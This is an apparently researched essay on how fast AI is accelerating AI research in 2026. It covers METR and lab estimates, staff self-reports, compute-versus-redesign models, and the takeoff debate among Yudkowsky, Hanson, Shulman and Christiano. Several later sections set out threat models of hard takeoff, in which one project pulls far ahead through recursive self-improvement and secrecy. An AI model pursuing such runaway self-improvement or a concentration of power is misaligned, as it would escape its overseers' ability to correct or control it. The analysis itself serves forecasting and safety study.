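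There is some reason to trust METR. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR's staff had not expected much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

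Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. Its public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a warning threshold, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed that threshold in July. METR and Anthropic worked from the same internal data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

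### Eight times as much code

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave a much larger number, reporting that the company's engineers were adding eight times as much finished code to its shared codebase per day as in earlier years. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of that code in May, compared with a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic warned that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

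Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, estimated how much research output rises when researchers produce eight times as much code. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding. If the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 1, each researcher's output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. The other elasticities in the table give almost the same answer.

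| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The gain hardly changes because researchers choose how to spend their time. If extra code is of little use without more thinking, they will spend less time coding, so AI must have made coding enormously faster for them to produce eight times as much code. A smaller speed-up explains the same output if extra code is very useful, because they will then code most of the day.

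Other corrections make more difference. AI probably speeds up routine code more than important code, which lowers the gain to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write longer programs for the same purpose. In a 2025 METR trial, developers added about 1.8 times as many lines (range 1.2 to 2.6) when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, the gain is only about 1.8 to 2.1. People also use AI to write programs they wouldn't have written by hand, such as a tool that diagrams a project's tasks. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, excluding any help AI gives with reading, planning or interpreting results.

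### Tasks that agents finish alone

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's compute had also grown greatly, so AI may not explain all of the increase.

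These figures measure activity, and an agent that runs all day may do a week's work or none. OpenAI cautions that the overall pace of research probably won't rise as fast as the figures. Researchers now ask each other for less technical support, which is one sign that agents do help. Attendance fell at several teams' sessions for troubleshooting experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

In October, agents working without any help completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026). Success varied widely with the type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the systems that run models.

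Suppose a researcher's whole job consisted of two- to four-hour tasks, and that handing one to an agent and checking the result took no time. With agents finishing 46 percent of the tasks, the researcher would finish the job 1.85 times as fast, compared with 1.3 times in March. The real gain could be smaller, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and must notice when an agent has failed. It could also be larger, because an agent that needs a little help can still save hours. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

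### Why self-reports mislead

METR's 2025 trial randomly assigned whether open-source developers could use AI on each task from their own projects. Afterwards, the developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them about 20 percent slower. The trial used models from early 2025, so the slowdown is out of date. Even on work they knew well, though, the developers misjudged whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, which Kwa attributes partly to their inexperience with the tools.

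In a later trial, METR could not run a proper comparison because AI by then helped developers so much that they were unwilling to work without it. A trial limited to the tasks that people will still do by hand would leave out many of those where AI helps most. METR also surveyed 349 researchers, engineers and managers between February and April 2026 about how they use AI at work. Kwa puts their average reported gain at about twofold, though this again relies on people's own impressions.

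METR's trial with Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 gave everyone some AI, which avoided the problem of people refusing to go without it. The 1.8-fold speed-up is therefore the gain from using a newer model instead of an older one on a single task, not the gain from AI as a whole.

Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and their median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which was meant to exclude extra work of little value. Those projects are hard to separate from extra work in practice. In April, Claude fixed more than 800 bugs of one kind, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent four years on them, so Anthropic did not gain four years of research.

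Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts the figure more strongly, and its author would expect powerful AI much sooner if the figure were correct. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and wording. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of the feedback loop also relies on a self-reported fourfold gain, so if that gain is exaggerated, self-sustaining acceleration is further away than they estimate.

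### From faster researchers to faster progress

Making researchers 2.5 times as productive speeds up research by less than that, because experiments also need compute. Kwa uses a formula from Greenblatt in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If compute is unchanged, a 2.5-fold gain in labour makes research about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes a 3.5-fold gain. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for March would make research about 2.1 times as fast. But the company said in April that its speedup from AI was "well short of" a doubling, so either the staff overestimated their gain or the formula puts too much weight on labour.

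Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's measured pace to the gain in labour it requires. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If only the algorithms speed up, they must advance 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace, and Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. If labour and experimental compute matter equally for finding better algorithms, labour must increase by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra roughly estimates today's gain in labour as tenfold, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff now report informally.

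By the same steps, the 2.5-fold gain in labour that Kwa estimates would make algorithms advance about 1.6 times as fast, and models would then improve 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast overall. That fits METR's figure for all developers much better than its 1.9 for Anthropic. AI could explain most of the 1.9 only if the gain in labour was far larger by October than Kwa inferred from the code of April to June, or if AI helps a great deal with work other than coding. Either is possible, since code output was rising quickly and Kwa assumed no help with other work. But the public evidence for a gain near tenfold is mostly self-reports.

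### More copies or better models?

Since training compute grew no faster than before, most of the extra progress METR measured presumably came from redesign, which people and AI agents did together. The labs were running many more agents than a year earlier, and better ones, so the gain in labour came partly from running more copies and partly from earlier redesigns.

The share of OpenAI's research compute that runs coding models internally grew a hundredfold in six months, or 6.6 doublings. This is the most useful published figure for separating the effects of more compute and better models. The best ECI score usually rises by 14 points a year, or 7 points in six months. By Cunningham and colleagues' formula, a 7-point rise lets the same amount of compute supply 2.9 to 8.2 times as much labour, which is 1.5 to 3 doublings. More compute would then account for roughly 70 to 80 percent of the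 growth in AI labour, and better models for the rest. If OpenAI's models improved twice as fast as the usual rate, better models would add 3 to 6 doublings, and at the upper end the split would be almost even.

This calculation treats every increase in compute as an increase in copies, which is probably wrong. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos costs about five times as much to use, which suggests it is about five times as large. If OpenAI's newer models also needed five times as much compute per token, a hundredfold increase in compute would produce only twenty times as many tokens. OpenAI's median researcher used about $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October, at list prices, and that increase could likewise come from more tokens or from more expensive ones.

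The extra compute would probably not have been much use without the better models, either. Labs had the chips in January and chose to use them for other things, presumably because agents were not yet worth running in such numbers. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study left more than half of their budget unspent, so a larger budget would hardly have helped. At Anthropic, code per engineer rose from 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter, a jump Kwa associates with Mythos Preview, and then reached 8 times. If a better model made it worthwhile to run many more copies, the formula counts a gain made possible by redesign as a gain from copying.

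Repeating one test with successive models gives cleaner evidence about redesign. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic also collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models for the next step. A judge, itself a Claude model that could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 51 percent of the time for Opus 4.5 and 64 percent for Mythos Preview. Using only wrong turns puts the researchers at a disadvantage, but it favours both models equally. Extra copies of Opus 4.5 might not have supplied this better judgement. The published results don't show how much compute each model used, though, so some of the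 improvement may come from longer thinking.

Running copies in parallel worked well in another Anthropic experiment, which had a clear score. The agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent in about a week. But people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over well to full-sized models.

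Cotra compares a tenfold gain to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have matched it by hiring any number of people. With the milder parallelisation penalty (an exponent of 0.7), matching it would take 27 times as many people, and with the harsher one (0.3) more than 2,000 times as many. The same penalty applies to copies working side by side. If each of OpenAI's agent-workdays were worth one human workday, its research organisation would have 4.1 times as much labour as before, but the gain would be only 2.7-fold with the milder penalty. So if a lab has a tenfold gain, its agents must do much of the work faster or better than people do, or it must run far more of them than OpenAI did in August.

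The hundredfold increase cannot happen again in the same way. If OpenAI started with 0.2 percent of its chips running agents, it had reached 20 percent by July. It could raise that share at most fivefold more, and only by giving up all its experiments and training. After that, more copies would have to come from new chips or from models that need less computing power. Any speedup from moving chips to agents is therefore temporary, while any speedup from better models could continue as long as the models keep improving.

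Public data cannot settle how large each part is. OpenAI disclosed how much the share grew but not the share itself, and METR's measure of progress comes from a different company. In both companies, new models arrived at the same time as heavier use. To complete the division, a company would have to publish four things for the same period:

- how much compute it spent each month on training, experiments and running agents, in absolute amounts
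- how many tokens each model version produced for research, and how much compute each token took
- how well each version did on a fixed set of research tasks at several budgets
- how fast its algorithmic efficiency improved, which is among the estimates that Anthropic redacted

Even these records would leave some doubt about whether better models caused the heavier use. A lab could remove that doubt with an experiment. It could give some of its researchers the newest model, others the previous model with the same compute, and a third group the previous model with ten times as much compute, then compare how far each group gets on the same projects. METR's trial of Fable 5 against Opus 4.6 roughly resembles the comparison between the first two groups. The third group would show whether more copies can make up for an older design.

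## Does the answer settle whether takeoff is soft or hard?

If a lab ran that experiment, it would learn how much a better design adds that more copies can't. It still couldn't work out the length of the takeoff from the result alone. The argument for a soft takeoff has four steps:

1. Redesign adds little beyond what more copies would add.
2. AI output therefore grows only about as fast as compute.
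3. Compute takes years to build.
4. Rivals can buy the same chips, so no project gets far ahead.

The argument for a hard takeoff has four steps too:

1. Redesign adds a great deal, and each gain helps the AI find the next.
2. The gains compound on chips that the project already has.
3. Each round of redesign takes days or weeks.
4. Rivals can't copy the new designs in time, so one project pulls far ahead within months.

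The value of redesign determines only the first two steps in each list. The other steps depend on how quickly people can build chips and train models, and on how long a lab can keep a secret.

Suppose a lab kept quadrupling its compute every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, and used all the added compute to run more unchanged copies of its AI. Its research output would take about 7 years to rise a thousandfold with the milder parallelisation penalty, and about 17 years with the harsher one.

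Some forecasters think the value of redesign nearly settles the question. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of AI 2027, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel 2026). Erdil said they disagreed mainly about whether better AIs could keep improving AI by many orders of magnitude with a fixed pool of compute. He thought this 10 to 20 percent likely within three years, and put Kokotajlo's figure above 50 percent.

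### Fast growth without redesign

Hanson's main example of a fast takeoff without a self-improving AI is an economy of emulations, which are working computer copies of particular human brains. Engineers would scan a brain in fine detail and simulate it, without needing to understand how it thinks. In his book with Yudkowsky, Hanson expects dozens of groups to try when an attempt with a 1 percent chance of success costs less than a billion dollars. Most would fail within a decade. When one succeeded, its closest rivals would probably be at most about a year behind, since there are few plausible approaches and the news would attract enormous investment.

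The leader would then try to make emulations cheaper to run. Hanson expects savings of several orders of magnitude at first, but thinks further savings would quickly become hard to find. Once an emulation cost much less than a skilled worker's wage, the leader would start selling copies. Regulators might take months or years to approve the copies, and customers would need time to reorganise their work around them.

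After that, the economy could grow very fast, because a firm that wanted more engineers could build more computers and copy the engineers it had. Hanson thinks output could double within months. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post on a later round of the debate, gives the current doubling time of world output as about 25 years. If output doubled every three months, it would grow sixteenfold in a year. That is fast enough for a hard takeoff, but many firms would share in the growth. Hanson expects a leading nation to dominate the world at most about as much as Britain did after it began the Industrial Revolution.

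This scenario still involves some redesign, since making emulations cheaper means changing them, even if the change only allows more copies to run. Yudkowsky objected that anyone who could make an emulation a thousand times cheaper without driving it insane would also know enough to make it smarter. So Hanson's example supports the claim that growth can be fast without smarter minds, but not that it can be fast without better software.

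Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, replied that cheap copies could let one group pull far ahead. He started from a simple equation:

growth of knowledge = h × e

Here h is the project's hardware, and e is the number of emulated researchers each unit of hardware can run. As the researchers learn more about emulation, they find ways to raise e. With ten times the hardware, a project would make the same improvements ten times as fast. Shulman therefore expected a sudden burst of progress when a project that had relied on a few thousand human staff gained access to a large share of a country's computers.

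For example, suppose 5,000 people took ten years to build the first good emulation, which is 50,000 researcher-years of work. Five million emulations would do the same amount of work in less than four days. But to make ten years of progress, they would need about a month with the milder parallelisation penalty and about 15 months with the harsher one, which might give Hanson's followers time to catch up.

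Shulman thought a government could give a project the hardware, and a private firm could buy it by selling music, books and games made by its emulations, without giving anyone else a copy of the emulations. He also pointed out that millions of copies of a few loyal people would begin with the same aims. The project could test their loyalty and regularly reset them to an earlier saved state, so they might cooperate better than any human organisation.

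Hanson doubted this, because twins fight and ideological movements split into factions. He also expected firms to choose people to scan for their sanity and earning power rather than their loyalty. His reply works well for emulations but less well for today's AI, because a company can restart every copy of its model from the same weights whenever it likes. The greater weakness in Shulman's argument is that it requires one project to have far more hardware than its rivals. If three companies had similar models and numbers of chips, all three could go through the same burst at about the same time.

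### Slow or shared growth despite redesign

Good redesigns can still produce slow growth if each new model takes months to train. But training runs may get shorter. When a lab finds a way to train a model with half the compute, it can train an equally good model in half the time, rather than a better one, and so update its models more often. In their simulation for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden tried a version in which labs use some of their software progress to shorten training, and their main conclusions still held.

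Growth could also be fast but shared if new designs leak. Hanson argued that humans got so far ahead of chimpanzees partly because chimpanzees couldn't copy what humans had learned. Farmers and industrialists could copy each other, and their leads were much smaller. An AI lab's rivals employ similar experts and use similar tools, so they could probably use a leaked training method quickly.

Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined its board, worries about leaks for a different reason. In an interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said that if a lab delayed releasing a very powerful AI for safety reasons, there was a good chance that someone would steal the system or the techniques for building it. Such a theft would make the takeoff less concentrated but not slower, and it could make it harder for the leading lab to stop.

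How much a leak matters depends on the speed of progress. Shulman observed that organisations quite often keep technical secrets for at least a few months. Suppose a lab keeps its methods secret for six months. If its AI becomes twice as capable every six months, the lab will be ahead by a factor of two when the secret gets out. If the AI becomes twice as capable every two weeks, the lead will be a factor of about 8,000. So even ordinary secrecy could let one project dominate a very fast takeoff.

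Trade could also spread the gains. A lab that sells access to its best AI is selling research help to its competitors, so all of them may speed up together. But the labs already keep some of their strongest models to themselves for a time, as Peter Wildeford notes in a comment Mowshowitz quotes. If an unreleased model made a lab's own research much faster, the lab might value that advantage more than the sales.

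Growth outside the labs may be slow even if redesign is fast inside them. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about existential risk expect human-level AI soon but think it will take very long to transform the physical world. Cotra proposes measuring takeoff by progress in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields would make each calendar year if AI took over all their intellectual work in 2028. Two people might give answers as different as two and a hundred, yet completely agree about how well AI can rewrite its own code.

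### Will weak self-improvement come first?

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that AI will help build better AI and that this will cause runaway growth. But he expects AI to be mediocre at self-improvement before it is great at it. A mediocre AI would already speed up research somewhat, so people would see the acceleration build. He also expects k, the further gain each gain brings, to pass 1 well before takeoff, while progress is still slow compared with what humans can do. In that case, forecasters could estimate the speed of takeoff from the pace of ordinary AI research.

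Yudkowsky answered that a feedback loop's behaviour can change abruptly even if its parts improve smoothly. As Astral Codex Ten reports, he pointed to the very large difference in output between a nuclear reaction with a k of 0.999 and one with a k of 1.001. He also doubted that "before" had to mean years before, and thought it might mean a month or even an hour.

For AI, though, the difference between 0.999 and 1.001 would take a long time to appear. Suppose the first redesign makes an AI 10 percent more capable. After 25 redesigns, the AI would be 10.5 times as capable as at the start if k was 0.999, and 11.1 times if k was 1.001, so nobody would notice when k passed 1. The results differ enormously only between a k well below 1 and a k well above it. So Yudkowsky's reply holds if a single discovery raises k a long way at once. If k rises gradually as AI takes over one research task after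 another, Christiano is right that there will be no sudden start.

Recent evidence fits a gradual rise better than a sudden one. The share of two- to four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents finish without help doubled between March and October 2026. There is a wide range of abilities between an AI that is useless for research and one that can do all of it. Astral Codex Ten compares this to laboratories where interns do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for some problems. But a gradual rise can still be quick, as this seven-month doubling was.

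Smooth progress can also have sudden effects. The same post gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper, while going from 66 to 200, at the same rate of improvement, transforms society. Such a takeoff could surprise nearly everyone without any change in how much redesign contributes.

Christiano has made predictions that could test his view that takeoff will be gradual. In 2022 he wrote that when AI doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields, with a median guess of about a trillion. METR's estimates suggest that Anthropic is now somewhere near that doubling. If AI were producing far less value in the rest of the economy than he predicted, that would count against his view, because AI would have become unusually good at AI research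 before it was much use elsewhere.

His forecasts have become more alarming since then. In early 2022 he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. In November 2026 he told Patel that superintelligence had about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if developers did not slow down. This forecast is compatible with gradual acceleration, which can still be very fast in its last part. But it fits badly with his economic test for a slow takeoff, because superintelligence could arrive before world output had doubled over any four-year period.

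### A simulation of the whole process

Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to combine these considerations. Their simulation begins when AI can do all of AI research. At a company, 30 equally capable AIs replace each human researcher, and each AI thinks 30 times as fast as a human, so the company has 900 times as much research labour. Davidson and Houlden assume that compute stays fixed from then on, and that nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal advice.

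The results depend mainly on three inputs. One is how much faster software improves right after automation. Davidson and Houlden use a range from 2 to 32 times the recent pace, with a median of 8. They based this range partly on a survey of five AI researchers, who gave estimates from 2 to 20 times for the speedup in AI progress as a whole.

Another input is r, the return to software research. After adjusting for the need for experimental compute and for AIs getting smarter, they use a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. This gives a 60 percent chance that progress keeps accelerating for at least a while after the initial jump.

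The last input is how far software can improve before it reaches a physical or mathematical limit. They guess that AI training could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient. In the simulation, r falls steadily as software approaches the limit, so every explosion eventually ends.

They assume that software has recently provided half of all AI progress and compute the other half. If compute is fixed, software has to make six years of its usual progress to match three years of ordinary AI progress. The table gives their results and, for comparison, a case in which software keeps improving at its initial speed.

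| AI progress | Time taken | Average software speed needed | Chance in the simulation | Chance if the initial speed never changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 1 year | 6 times the recent pace | About 60% | 60% |
| 3 years or more | 4 months | 18 times | About 40% | 21% |
| 10 years or more | 1 year | 20 times | About 20% | 17% |
| 10 years or more | 4 months | 60 times | About 10% | 0% |

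Compounding hardly changes the chance of making three years of progress in one year, because the cases where progress slows down roughly offset those where it speeds up. But it nearly doubles the chance of making that much progress in four months, and only compounding can fit ten years of progress into four months. The initial jump comes from running a vast number of fast copies, although those copies produce better software. So a takeoff lasting about a year might not need self-sustaining acceleration, but one lasting a few months probably would.

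For scale, Davidson and Houlden note that OpenAI took three years to get from GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to its reasoning model o3. Drawing on an estimate by Greenblatt, they suggest that six years of progress could turn 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts into 30 million superintelligent ones, each thinking four times as fast as before.

The weakest part is probably the assumption about experiments. Davidson and Houlden set the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute to 1, so more labour always helps. The estimate for American manufacturing would instead limit progress to five or six times its present speed, making even the easiest result in the table barely possible and the other three impossible. They don't put much faith in their exact numbers. But they also ignore all growth in compute, which would speed up progress.

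### Forecasts based on METR's figure

Several people now expect takeoff sooner because METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation assumes that METR is right about the size and cause of the speed-up, and that no shortage of ideas or experimental compute stops it from growing.

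Thepace of takeoff depends heavily on whether speedups compound. As a made-up example, suppose AI progress that used to take a year now takes six months. If the speed doubled after each year's worth of progress, the next year's worth would take three months and the one after that six weeks, and all five years' worth would take less than 12 months. If the speed rose by only 20 percent each time, five years' worth would take about 22 months. If it stayed at twice the old pace, they would take 30 months. METR's current measurement would be the same in all three cases, so it can't show which is right.

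The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, made a more detailed forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It covers two milestones and assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. The first is the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, which they describe as the point where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI. The forecasters all think this will probably happen in 2027. The second is AI that beats top human experts at virtually every task, and they give a 35 to 65 percent chance that it will arrive before 2028. If the first milestone came in 2027 and the second followed before 2028, they would be less than a year apart.

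The forecast date for the AI researcher depends little on compounding. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line, with no further acceleration, gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated gave late 2027, and its staff's reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. Compounding matters much more afterwards, when AI has to go from being the best researcher to being the best at nearly everything.

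Lifland and colleagues also used their older model of AI progress, which gave a date of February 2027. They kept only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by the factor of 1.7 that they infer from METR's report. But even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a large speed-up by November 2026. Because the model did so badly here, the few futures that match the new data may not be a good guide to what comes next. They say they don't yet know why the model was wrong.

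The group's earlier scenario, AI 2027, described a takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, which is closer to a soft takeoff. But in a newer comparison by Lifland and colleagues, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario. AI's abilities may therefore be behind schedule while its effect on research is ahead.

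Other forecasters moved in the same direction but not as far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, partly because small differences in acceleration can shift the date a great deal. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects superintelligence by 2030, but earlier in the year thought it was probably most of a decade away. Nearly all of these updates rely on METR's report, so they don't independently confirm it. Erdil knew of the report and still has a median date of 2040 for full automation.

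| Who | Date | Gain expected from redesign | Takeoff expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 2008–2013 | Very large and compounding | Hard, with one project far ahead |
| Hanson | 2008 | Some large early savings, then many small gains | Very fast growth shared by many firms |
| Shulman | 2008 | Large once a project can run millions of copies | Hard, possibly led by one group or state |
| Christiano | 2018–2022 | Rises gradually as AI takes over research | Probably gradual and shared, with a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff |
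| Thorstad | 2024 | Limited, as improvements get harder to find | No good reason to expect an explosion |
| Davidson and Houlden, for Forethought | August 2025 | 60% chance that progress keeps accelerating | Probably three or more years of progress in one year |
| Naam | 2026 | Loop five to ten times too weak to sustain itself | Very rapid progress, but no explosion |
| Cotra | November 2026 | Compounding, if the naive extrapolation holds | Superintelligence within a year in that case |
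| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Large, especially once AI does all the research | 35–65% chance of AI beating top experts at nearly everything before 2028 |
| Patel | November 2026 | Many years of progress squeezed into one | Superintelligence by 2030 |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Possibly enough for a rapid explosion | One-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year without a slowdown |
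| Erdil | November 2026 | 10–20% chance of a long-lasting loop within three years | Probably slower, with full automation around 2040 |
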